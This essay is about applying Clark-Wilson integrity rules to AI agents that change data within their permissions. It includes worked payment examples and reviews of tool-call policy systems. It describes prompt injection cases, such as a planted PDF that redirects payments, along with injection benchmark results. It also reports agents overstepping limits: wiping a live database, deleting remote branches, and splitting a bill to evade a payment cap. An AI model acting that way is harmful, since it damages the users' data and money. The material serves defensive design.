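# Integrity Constraints on AI Agents Acting Within Their Permissions

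## Permission to act and correctness of the act

Integrity constraints are rules that keep the data in a computer system correct while people and programs change it. For example, accounting software may refuse to take money out of one account without adding it to another. AI agents now make changes like these too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that delete files, change cloud servers and pay out cryptocurrency for their users. Access control, the set of rules on who may perform which operation on which resource, keeps an agent away from data it should not use. Integrity constraints address the case where an agent is allowed to change the data but changes it incorrectly, which access control does much less to prevent.

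### Agents, tool calls and access lists

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting on software systems through tools. The model only produces text, so it acts by making a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The program that runs the model first shows it a description of each available function. The model then writes a request, such as `pay(invoice=203, amount=4800)`. The program reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, which may affect what the model does next.

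A payment system makes two checks before it runs such a request. The first, authentication, establishes whose request it is from a credential the program attaches, such as a password or digital token. The second, authorization, determines whether that identity may do what is requested. Surapani and colleagues keep these apart because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. They also point out that many parties can be involved in one request. In a firm's accounts department, for example, the model picks the action, a bookkeeper has set the task, the surrounding program holds the token, and the database receives the request.

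An access list is the plainest record of what each identity may do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, describe access control as determining which resources an agent may access, which operations it may perform and under what conditions. For an agent that pays a firm's bills, the list might look like this:

| Who | Operation | Resource | Condition |
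|---|---|---|---|
| Bill-paying agent | read, write | invoice table | none |
| Bill-paying agent | read, write | payment table | no single payment above $5,000 |
| Bill-paying agent | read, write | vendor table | none |

The agent's permitted scope is everything these lines allow, including actions that no one at the firm would want. A $6,000 payment or an attempt to read the payroll falls outside the scope and fails. The list can't be used to check whether a payment within the scope is correct, because it doesn't include how much the firm owes on an invoice, whether the firm has already paid it, or what the vendor delivered.

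### Integrity

Data have integrity when they are valid and have changed only in proper ways. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson brought this idea from accounting practice into computer security in 1987. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, write that Clark and Wilson's model aims to preserve the consistency and validity of data both inside and outside an application.

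Records are internally consistent when they agree with each other and externally consistent when they agree with the world. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge page, says that external consistency can be tested by counting the actual stock and comparing it with the stock list, or by checking the money the company holds against the ledgers. A program can test internal consistency by itself by comparing rows. To test external consistency, it needs a report from outside, such as a stock count, a bank statement or a signed delivery note, and that report can be wrong too.

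Suppose the bill-paying agent works for a firm with $50,000 in cash. Invoice 203 is for 40 chairs at $120 each, or $4,800. If all goes well, the agent adds a $4,800 row to the payment table, the bank sends the money, the open balance on invoice 203 goes from $4,800 to zero, and cash falls to $45,200. The chairs are in the office. The same access list also allows each of the following:

- **(a)** The agent records a payment of $4,800 but reduces the debt by only $480. The invoice still shows $4,320 open, so payments and open balance now add up to $9,120 on a bill of $4,800. The next payment run may well send the vendor another $4,320.
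- **(b)** The agent pays, the reply from the payment system gets lost, and the agent sends the request again. The vendor receives $9,600 and cash falls to $40,400. Zhou and Zhang note this hazard for agents in general: a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.
- **(c)** A different bill comes to $9,600, which is over the limit. The agent settles it with two payments of $4,800.
- **(d)** A PDF attached to an email contains a notice that the chair vendor has changed banks. The agent overwrites the account number in the vendor table, and the next payment goes to whoever wrote the PDF.
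- **(e)** The agent pays invoice 203 in full, once, and the records balance to the cent. The chairs never arrived.

The $480 slip breaks internal consistency, and a program comparing the payment table with the invoice table would find it. The same program would usually find the double payment, because the payments on that invoice exceed the bill. (If the record of the first payment was lost along with the reply, the tables would agree and only the bank statement would reveal the second $4,800.) The false account number and the missing chairs break external consistency, so comparing rows will not reveal them. After the split payment, all the records agree and the vendor has exactly what the firm owes. But the firm presumably set the limit to stop the agent from committing larger sums on its own, and the agent has just done so in two steps. This is why the definition of integrity covers how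 data changed as well as whether they are valid.

Human accounts departments regularly make several of these errors. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reports that Trustmi found errors in $5 billion of $240 billion in payments over a year, or one dollar in 48. Trustmi's business is catching such errors, so it has an interest in large numbers. Duplicate invoices and duplicate payments made up about half of the $5 billion, and data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches made up 20% each. Large organisations like those involved often already have purchase-order matching and duplicate detection.

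### Error, misreading and manipulation

Wrong acts within the permitted scope have roughly three kinds of cause. The first is honest error, in which the agent has the right aim but gets a fact wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which sets out the risks the company considered for its coding agent, gives the example of an agent that treats a shared resource as one reserved for testing. The $480 slip and the double payment are also honest errors.

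An agent may have the facts right but misread what the user wanted. One user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. An agent told to clear all of this week's bills and keep each payment under $5,000 could make a similar mistake by splitting a larger bill into smaller payments. The person giving the instruction can be partly at fault, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) has a separate class for well-meaning operators who specify a task badly or give an agent too broad a scope.

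Manipulation by outside text, or prompt injection, happens when someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result and the agent follows them, as with the PDF containing the new bank details. Any of the three causes could lead an agent to pay for missing chairs. It might overlook a delivery record, read "pay on the due date" too literally, or receive a convincing bill from a vendor who never shipped anything. Anthropic also lists a model that pursues its own goal, but wrote at the time that it was not seeing this in practice.

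How common each cause looks depends on which reports one counts. Wang and colleagues collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and kept 199 for analysis. Among 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 88 involved an adversary. Among the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The agents had mostly done their assigned tasks but missed an ordinary hazard. The most common label among the 72 was "wrong target" (23 cases), which covers a wrong recipient, amount, file or database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures without an adversary among 487 records, and in 87 of the 92 somebody suffered a real consequence. Neither catalog measures how often agents fail, since both depend on what people disclose. A well-made fraud may also be harder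 to notice than a deleted database, so the share of manipulation could be higher than these counts suggest.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises an accident, similar to the bill-paying example, from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An agent reconciling a financial company's ledger encountered one corrupted value, repeatedly tried to repair it, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour.

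Wang and colleagues also tested whether the causes named in such reports actually lead to the harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the blamed hazard, and ran agents on both versions. In one rebuild, the user asks for a repair to a demo application whose tests recreate a table in a database shared with the live site. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. This happened in about half the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the rebuilds, agents on five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Because the rebuilds are based on situations where an agent had already failed, these rates don't indicate how often such harm occurs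 in everyday work. They do show that an ordinary hazard can cause harm without any hostile text, in which case a filter for injected instructions would not detect it.

A rule about results depends less on why the agent acted. If payments on an invoice may not exceed the amount billed, the second $4,800 payment fails whether the agent lost a reply or followed a planted instruction. Manipulation still matters when the check relies on what the agent reports. For example, asking the agent whether the chairs arrived helps little if a forged delivery note has misled it.

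### Too much permission and wrong use of a needed one

Removing permissions can prevent some damaging actions by AI agents, but some agents need those permissions to do their work. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that lists software security risks, traces damaging actions by AI systems to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Many accidents fit this explanation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Amazon agent that had inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took a cloud service offline. In July 2026, according to a developer's account in Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the model Claude Opus 5 wiped a website's live database by mistakenly passing it to a tool that clears any database it receives. The agent could have done the same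 work on a copy, without permission to change the live data. A bill-paying agent can't work only on a copy, because it has to make real payments.

OWASP has a separate entry for tool misuse. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* restates OWASP's definition of it as an agent using a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way while staying within its authorized privileges. One can distinguish tool misuse from excessive permissions by asking whether removing a permission would prevent the wrong act and still let the agent do its job.

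Removing the agent's write access to the invoice table would prevent the $480 slip, but the agent then could not record the correct $4,800 reduction either, and every paid bill would stay open. The double payment requires the same permission as the first payment. A cap of one payment a day would prevent it, but would also block every other bill due that day. To prevent the split payment, the firm could lower the limit to $4,000, but the agent then could not pay invoice 203 in one payment and could still settle the $9,600 bill in three payments of $3,200. The case of the missing chairs involves only the permission to pay. More access would help here, because an agent that can read the warehouse's delivery records has something to compare the invoice with.

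In the case of the changed bank details, the agent had more access than it needed to pay vendors. It has to read the account number but not write it, so the firm can withdraw write access to the vendor table and the agent will still pay bills. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns of this kind of accumulation, where an agent with access to email, procurement and payments collapses a company's financial controls into one identity. But vendors do change banks, and somebody has to enter the new number. If updating vendor records is part of the agent's job, it can't do that part without write access, and a clerk who took it over would receive the same PDF.

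Zhou and Zhang survey access-control systems that go well beyond the table above. Progent evaluates conditions on the arguments of each tool call, and VIGIL checks the order of events and the flow of values across several calls. A policy of that sort could refuse a second payment on invoice 203, provided the monitor observes both calls, so the border between access control and integrity constraints is not sharp. But whoever writes the policy must first work out what makes a payment correct, including which invoice it belongs to, how much is still owed and what the firm has already paid. A rule that depends on those facts is an integrity constraint, whichever software enforces it. For the chairs, the rule will still need a delivery record that somebody can trust.

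## The Clark-Wilson integrity model

Accountants had rules for people with access to the books long before the books were kept on computers. David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these rules into a model for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which Katzke and Ruthberg reprint. In the model, people can change important data only by running approved programs, and no single person may run all the programs that a sensitive task requires.

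### Controlling disclosure and controlling change

Clark and Wilson were responding to the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for judging the security of computer systems. The criteria centred on preventing the disclosure of classified information to people without the right clearance.

Controlling who may read each file isn't enough to prevent disclosure, because a cleared user can copy secret material into a file that anyone may read. A program can also do this without the knowledge of the user running it. Clark and Wilson compare this to photocopying a classified document, cutting off the markings with scissors and copying it again. Systems that meet the Orange Book's higher grades therefore label every file. Once a program has read a secret file, it can write only to files with a label at least as restrictive, and no user can turn this check off.

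Labels of this kind help keep data secret but do little to keep it correct. A payroll clerk with the right label and write permission can enter any salary. As Clark and Wilson note, a user who may write an item may do so "in any way he chooses". They propose letting the clerk run certain programs on the payroll, such as one that applies an agreed raise, but not write to it directly. In the bill-paying agent's access list, permission to run a payment program on the invoice table would likewise replace permission to write to that table.

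Clark and Wilson concluded that companies need different mechanisms from the ones in the Orange Book. As evidence, they pointed to three security packages in common use (RACF, ACF2 and CA-TopSecret). All three had received only C grades, which don't require mandatory controls, yet companies considered them rather effective. Companies can be wrong about their own security, so this is fairly weak evidence. Others were asking the same question at the time. *Computer Security Policy Issues* (Ware, 1987), a talk from that November, compared the threats to government and commercial systems and discussed whether the two sides could share objectives.

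### Two mechanisms from bookkeeping

Clark and Wilson took two mechanisms from accounting, the well-formed transaction and separation of duty. A transaction is well-formed if it changes data only in a fixed way that keeps the data valid.

Clark and Wilson's main example is double-entry bookkeeping. According to the book chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*, it evolved in medieval times to control fraud, when some businesses grew too large for the owner's family to supervise and had to hire outside managers. Jewish merchants in Cairo kept double-entry records in the twelfth century, and the first book on the subject appeared in 1494.

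Every transaction goes into at least two accounts, and the entries have to match. When the firm pays invoice 203, for example, one entry takes $4,800 out of cash and the other takes $4,800 off what the firm owes its vendors. If a clerk writes $480 in the second entry, the two differ by $4,320 and the books don't balance. Somebody who never saw the payment can find the mismatch later by adding up the accounts. A program can prevent this mismatch by making both entries from a single amount. It must also make both entries or neither, since a crash between them would leave the books out of balance.

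Bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct a mistake by adding a new entry. The books therefore served as their own log, and any sign of erasure suggested fraud.

Double-entry bookkeeping doesn't reveal that an order of chairs never arrived, because the books balance anyway. Computers usually have no sensors to detect the chairs, so Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duty, which divides an operation into steps that different people must perform. Their example is a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. Payment is authorised only after the other three steps. An employee who could do all four could place an order with a made-up company and pay it. If a different person performs each step, some of them would have to conspire to commit this fraud.

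For Clark and Wilson, the most basic separation is between the person who creates or certifies a transaction and the people who run it on live data. Introducing and using a new way of changing the accounts then takes at least two people.

### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson call the data that the integrity policy covers *constrained data items*, of which the invoice and payment tables would be examples. All other data, including what a user types, are *unconstrained data items*. A *transformation procedure* is a program that changes constrained data, and it corresponds to the well-formed transaction. An *integrity verification procedure* checks whether the constrained data are valid, much as an audit does.

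Rules C1 to C5 concern certification, in which a person judges whether a procedure or list is right for the particular application. Rules E1 to E4 concern enforcement, which the computer system carries out the same way for every application. The table lists the rules in the paper's order and adds an example for a firm that pays bills.

| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must properly establish that all constrained data are valid at the time they run. | A nightly program compares payments with invoices and the cash account with the bank statement. |
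| C2 | Each transformation procedure must take valid data to another valid state. The certifier lists the data on which it may run. | `pay_invoice` lowers the open balance by exactly the sum it pays. Its list covers invoices, payments and cash. |
| E1 | The system keeps the lists from C2 and allows changes to constrained data only through a listed procedure. | An attempt to edit the invoice table directly fails. |
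| E2 | The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and runs nothing else. | A bookkeeper may run `pay_invoice`. A warehouse clerk may not. |
| C3 | The list in E2 must separate duties properly. | No user can both record a delivery and pay for it. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a procedure. | The bookkeeper logs in with a password. |
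| C4 | Each procedure must write enough to a log to allow someone to reconstruct what it did. Procedures can add to the log but not change it. | Each payment adds a line with the user, invoice and amount. |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input must turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input is. | `pay_invoice` rejects an amount with a letter in it. |
| E4 | Only someone with authority to certify a procedure or data item may change its lists, and that person may not run what he or she can certify. | The certifier of `pay_invoice` can let a bookkeeper use it but can't pay a bill with it. |

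Each entry in the E2 list is a triple of user, procedure and data, such as `(bookkeeper, pay_invoice, (invoices, payments, cash))`. An ordinary access list omits the procedure. Since every triple also names a procedure and its data, E2 makes E1 logically unnecessary. Clark and Wilson keep E1 anyway, partly to show that internal and external consistency are separate problems and partly because two lists with wildcards can be shorter than one.

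In *Secure Databases*, Ge, Polack and Laleau (2004) work out the triples for a university's exam marks. A lecturer can change a mark only by marking the paper, an administrator only by entering data, and the exam board only by reviewing marks. Listing every triple that involves a mark shows the designer that three roles handle it before it reaches the student. The list doesn't guarantee that three different people fill those roles, because a lecturer who also had an administrator's account could carry out two of the steps.

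### The argument that data stay valid

Clark and Wilson argue by induction that constrained data stay valid however many procedures run. Let *V* be the set of valid states and *s*₀ the state of the data when a verification procedure last approved them. The procedures *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ then run in order, and each produces a new state, *s*ₖ = *T*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁).

1. The starting state *s*₀ is in *V*, because the verification procedure checked it (rule C1).
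2. If *s*ₖ₋₁ is in *V*, then *s*ₖ is in *V*, because somebody has certified that *T*ₖ takes valid data to valid data (rule C2).
3. So *s*₁ is in *V*, therefore *s*₂ is too, and so on up to *s*ₙ.

This greatly reduces the checking needed. Ten procedures can run in 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 steps, and certifying the ten procedures covers all of them.

The starting state matters because C2 covers only what a procedure does to valid data. After the $480 slip, for example, a correct payment procedure would pay the $4,320 that invoice 203 still shows as open, although the firm owes nothing. A working group at a workshop on the model later that year noted that valid data can become invalid for many reasons, and concluded that a system may need special procedures to repair invalid data.

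Step 2 also assumes that only certified procedures change the data. If an administrator can open the invoice table in an editor, an unchecked change can come between two checked ones, which breaks the chain. Rule E1 prevents this only if the underlying software is secure. Workshop participants gave the example of "superzapping", in which someone uses a low-level tool to alter data without going through the application.

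Every procedure on the list also has to be correct. If `pay_invoice` drops a zero when it reduces the debt, it takes the books from balanced to unbalanced the first time it runs. E1 doesn't prevent this, because the system checks only that the procedure is on the list.

Finally, the procedures must run as if one at a time. Data may be invalid halfway through a procedure, for example after it has reduced cash but before it has reduced the debt, so another procedure that starts then may not start from a valid state. Suppose two copies of `pay_invoice` start together. Both read an open balance of $4,800 and cash of $50,000, both send the money, and both record $45,200 as the new cash balance. The bank has sent $9,600 and holds $40,400. If the second copy had waited for the first to finish, it would have read an open balance of zero and sent no money. Clark and Wilson mention this premise in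 a footnote and leave it to the database, since most database systems at the time could already make simultaneous procedures behave as if they ran in turn.

### Limits that Clark and Wilson acknowledge

Certification is usually manual work that has to be repeated after every program change, and Clark and Wilson describe it as complex and prone to error. They therefore wanted as few certification rules as possible, and considered moving work from certification to enforcement an important research goal.

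Rules about order are an example of what Clark and Wilson hoped to move from programs into system enforcement. A firm may want to record a delivery before it pays, but it can't state this directly with any of the nine rules. A programmer has to store the delivery status in a constrained data item and write a test for it into the payment procedure. The policy then exists only inside a program, and the system can't enforce it separately. The same problem arises when someone splits a $9,600 bill into two payments of $4,800. The data are valid after each payment, so the inductive argument still holds, and the firm can prevent the split only by having the procedure add up earlier payments on the same bill.

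Separation of duty fails when the people responsible for the separate steps collude. Auditors state in a standard disclaimer that they assume no collusion, and Clark and Wilson report that relying on this seemingly risky assumption has proved very effective in practice. A firm can make collusion harder by choosing people at random for each step, since conspirators then can't count on being assigned together.

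In comments written after the workshop, Clark and Wilson added that a computer cannot determine whether two of its accounts belong to the same person. They suggest requiring two people to register a new user, though they note that some people obtain several passports. The model also gives a lot of discretion to whoever sets up the lists. The proper separation of duties depends on the application, and the system is less able to prevent mistakes or abuse by this administrator than by an ordinary user.

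### The 1987 workshop

Thirty-eight researchers, system designers, consultants and corporate security managers met at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987 to test the model. According to the summary in the proceedings, edited by Katzke and Ruthberg, they generally agreed that it was a useful first approximation but not completely consistent or complete. The closing session allowed only negative comments, so it probably made their opinion of the model seem harsher than it was.

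The working group on assurance, whose members included Clark, most doubted the induction. Its spokesman questioned whether the argument was sound for anything but toy systems. The group's report calls the paper's definition of "valid" extremely vague. If "valid" only means that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts in any way that keeps the totals equal. Even if it means more than that, a procedure may keep its own data consistent and still damage the data as a whole.

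Suppose `pay_invoice` checks only that the payments on an invoice don't exceed the amount billed. It can pay eleven invoices of $4,800 without breaking that rule, even if the firm has only $50,000 and ends up overdrawn by $2,800. The induction still holds if "valid" means the same thing at every step and covers all the data. But then whoever certifies `pay_invoice` has to consider cash and everything else a payment might affect, and a new rule about valid data can mean certifying every procedure again. The group asked for a machine-checked proof for even a trivial system, and for a worked example from a real one.

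Participants were also unsure what the verification procedure was for. Clark and Wilson replied that the proof needs it only to establish that the data starts in a valid state, which an empty database would also do. They wanted it mainly as a practical safeguard in case the other controls fail, just as firms with good controls still balance their books once a year. An error then stays hidden only if two separate procedures miss it.

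The assurance group doubted that the check and the transaction would be separate. A programmer would probably write the check as a mirror image of the transaction's specification, and most specification errors are omissions. If the specification leaves out currency conversion, both programs will leave it out. A stock count or a bank statement is less likely to contain the same mistake, and Clark and Wilson agreed that a serious check must compare the data with the outside world. This is hard for something like an election forecast, which can't be compared with the result until the votes are in.

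Another difficulty was deciding where the protected system ends. The assurance group pointed out that protected data are of little use if an uncertified program displays them wrongly to the person making a decision. As part of verification, auditors write to a bank's customers to confirm their balances, but no computer system can guarantee that the letters go out. Two companies that exchange invoices electronically may have no common authority to certify the procedures on both sides. Clark and Wilson partly conceded the general point, writing that they could address activities outside the computer only peripherally.

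### Evidence from working systems

IBM's Advanced Administrative System, begun in 1966, was the best answer to the charge that the rules suit only toy systems. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, described it in a paper for the workshop. The system processed hundreds of thousands of business transactions a day for tens of thousands of users, who could change data only through fixed transaction types. Programmers worked on a separate system with test data. Murray concluded that the system, which was older than the model, fully implemented the nine rules. However, IBM relied on the developer, owner and maintainer of each transaction type to certify that it was correct, and Murray offers no proof that the data stayed valid. The system is therefore good evidence that a large organisation can work under the rules, but much weaker evidence for the model's inductive argument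 that the data stays valid.

Murray disagreed with Clark and Wilson about rule C3, which leaves it to people to judge whether duties are properly separate. An early audit at IBM had found many users with combinations of permissions that good practice would rule out. As the number of transaction types grew, managers could no longer know all the conflicts, so IBM built a table of incompatible pairs. At first, the system only warned managers who were about to grant an incompatible pair. Further audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM changed the system to block such grants unless a higher-level security administrator made an exception. Murray took this as proof that software can, and in a large system must, enforce much of C3.

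Strict rules also had side effects. When applications refused to let one person hold two permissions that a job required, managers sometimes innocently gave that person a second user account, which left the controls confused and possibly useless.

Theodore Lee and William Shockley, two of the other participants, challenged the claim that Orange Book mechanisms can't provide integrity. Lee's design gives each user role and each kind of protected data its own integrity label. A transformation procedure becomes a partly trusted program that may read data with one label and write data with another. A cashier's program could then accept entries from cashiers and update the cash account, which the cashiers could not write to directly. The working group on granularity accepted that such a scheme was possible but did not find it particularly useful or enlightening to force the model into that form.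 The assurance group examined several existing and planned secure systems and declared that enforcing the E rules was a solved problem. If that is right, Clark and Wilson overstated the need for new mechanisms, and most of the remaining difficulty lies in the C rules.

Robert Courtney, a security consultant, objected to any general integrity policy in a letter that one commenter at the closing session called quite compelling. How good data need to be depends on their use. Someone who wants to know roughly where a person lives needs only the first three digits of a local telephone number, while someone who wants to call needs every digit. A general policy can therefore require only that data be good enough for their purpose, which gives little guidance. The objection has less force against the nine rules than against a universal definition of valid data, because Clark and Wilson leave that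 definition to each application. But a firm can still follow all nine rules and have poor data if it has certified its procedures against the wrong standard.

Ge and colleagues found a more technical obstacle when they applied the model to databases. SQL, the standard database language, mostly grants permission for simple operations on tables, such as reading or deleting rows, and has no direct equivalent of the triple. An administrator can come close by letting a user run a stored procedure, a program kept inside the database, without giving that user access to the tables. But Ge and colleagues note that some transactions can't take this form, for instance because they need complex algorithms or access to other systems. SQL also has an option that lets users pass their permissions on to others, which contradicts E4. When a program outside the database has to do the work, any constrained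 data it receives become unconstrained, and a certified procedure has to validate them before they can go back in.

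## Tools as transformation procedures

AI agents already act by requesting named functions, so Clark and Wilson's rules apply to them quite directly. The firm's invoice, payment and cash tables are the constrained data. The tools that change these tables are the transformation procedures, and the agent takes the user's place in the triple, as in `(bill-paying agent, pay_invoice, (invoices, payments, cash))`. Everything the AI model writes, including the arguments of its tool calls, is unconstrained data, which the tool must validate or reject under rule C5.

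Under rule E1, the agent must have no way to change the tables except through the tool. The program behind the tool therefore holds the database password, and the agent can only call that program. Rule E4 prohibits an agent from writing a tool, approving it and running it on live data by itself.

### Three interfaces to the same tables

The amount of protection depends on what the tools let the agent express. Suppose first that the firm gives the agent a tool that runs any SQL statement, or a shell from which it can start a database program. To pay invoice 203, the agent writes every change itself:

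```
INSERT INTO payments (invoice, amount) VALUES (203, 4800);
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 4800 WHERE name = 'cash';
UPDATE invoices SET open = open - 480 WHERE id = 203;
```

The third line contains the $480 slip. The database accepts it because the statement is valid SQL and the agent has permission to write to the table.

A general tool such as `update_row(table, row, column, value)`, with a matching tool for adding rows, prevents the agent from deleting a table or changing a thousand rows at once. But the agent still chooses every value, so it can record a payment of $4,800 and then set the open balance to $4,320. It also loses the ability to group the three changes into a SQL transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all. Each change is now a separate call, so the books stay out of balance if the agent stops halfway.

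With a narrow tool, the agent writes only `pay_invoice(invoice_id=203, amount=4800)`. It chooses a bill and a sum, and the program works out which rows to change:

```
pay_invoice(invoice_id, amount):
  begin transaction
    inv  = read and lock invoices[invoice_id]
    cash = read and lock accounts["cash"]

    reject unless inv exists
    reject unless amount is a positive sum in whole cents
    reject unless inv.billed <= 5000
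    reject unless amount <= inv.open
    reject unless amount <= cash.balance

    add to payments: invoice_id, inv.vendor, amount
    cash.balance = cash.balance - amount
    inv.open     = inv.open - amount
    add to log: time, caller, invoice_id, amount
  commit transaction
```

A rejection cancels the whole transaction. The locks make a second copy of the procedure wait until the first has finished. Afterwards, a separate program sends each new payment to the bank once, using the account number in the vendor table.

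Wrong act (a) combines a $4,800 payment with a $480 reduction of the debt. No arguments to `pay_invoice` can produce this mismatch, because the tool takes one number and uses it for both. Let *B* be the amount billed, *P* the total of the payments so far and *O* the open balance, with *P* + *O* = *B* at the start. After a payment of any amount *a*, the sum is (*P* + *a*) + (*O* − *a*), which is still *B*. The agent can still pay $480 when the user wanted $4,800, but then the vendor receives $480 and the invoice correctly shows $4,320 open.

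The procedure also prevents some of the other wrong acts. A second payment of $4,800 fails because the open balance is zero. A repeated part payment could still get through if the agent pays $2,000, loses the reply and tries again, because the second $2,000 fits within the remaining $2,800. To prevent this, the tool can require a number for each request and reject any number it has already received. The $9,600 bill fails at the first payment because the limit now applies to the bill. The agent can't supply an account number, but a false one already in the vendor table would still receive the money. The missing chairs remain a problem because the procedure doesn't check deliveries.

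The procedure also doesn't help if the agent pays the wrong bill. `pay_invoice(230, 4800)` may be a valid change to the books even though the user asked for invoice 203. This is a serious gap, since "wrong target" was the most common label among the accidents in ordinary use that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected. Finer permissions can close part of it.

### Policies over tool names and arguments

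Several systems place a check between the agent and its tools. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe in detail, uses a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. For the bill-paying agent, a rule might allow `pay_invoice` when the invoice is 203 and the amount is at most $4,800. When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

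1. It picks out the rules for the named tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of one, it blocks the call.
3. It tests the "allow" rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of one, the call runs.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request. The model can also propose changes as the agent gathers information. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's name on a messaging service, the new policy may allow messages to that name only. Because a planted instruction could mislead this model too, Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the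 set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant text to redirect an agent. On AgentDojo, which includes banking and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these runs, the system approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison had no effect on the results. The low rates instead suggest that the model, GPT-4o, wrote good policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and 6% of the updates needed that review.

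Both benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, so they provide little evidence about the accidents that cause most of the harm in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the least privilege the task requires, such as causing a wrong payment by an agent whose job is to make payments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong when writing them by hand.

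*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a more flexible kind of rule with three parts: an event, a condition and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son. The event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The event can also be a change in the environment, and the response can also be to stop the agent, run another action or have the model re-examine its plan. The condition is a small program written for the particular application, so it can look up facts that the tool call doesn't contain.

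AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe runs in tests with agents that execute code. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 did less well in tests with simulated household robots. They were right in about 96% of the cases they flagged but missed 29% of the hazards. The missed hazards are more worrying than the false alarms because they go unchecked.

A third design, which *Before the Tool Call* calls pre-action authorization, gives each agent a signed "passport" with its capabilities and limits, for instance $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Before each call, the system checks that the passport is active, that it includes the capability, and that the arguments stay within the limits. The supporting evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under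 the strictest one. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the agent couldn't have paid invoice 203 either. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't get a forbidden call past the check. It doesn't show that a policy can stop bad payments while letting good ones through. (The author founded the company that develops the system.)

### Permissions derived from the user's request

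A standing policy for the bill-paying agent has to cover every bill the agent might pay. The user's request is usually much narrower, and two systems use that request to set the permissions for a single task.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes a policy from the user's request and from context that the developer trusts. If the user asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the trusted context might include colleagues' addresses but not the text of any email, since a stranger could have written it. The policy then allows the agent to send emails from the user's address to work addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. Ordinary code checks each action against these rules.

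An agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 file and email tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested security with only one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

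Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer limits the policies it can write. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that Conseca can't determine in advance which actions to allow when they depend on data it hasn't seen, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests. The same problem arises with "Pay this week's bills." Unless the policy writer is allowed to read the invoice table, it can't determine that invoice 203 is due or that the bill is for $4,800.

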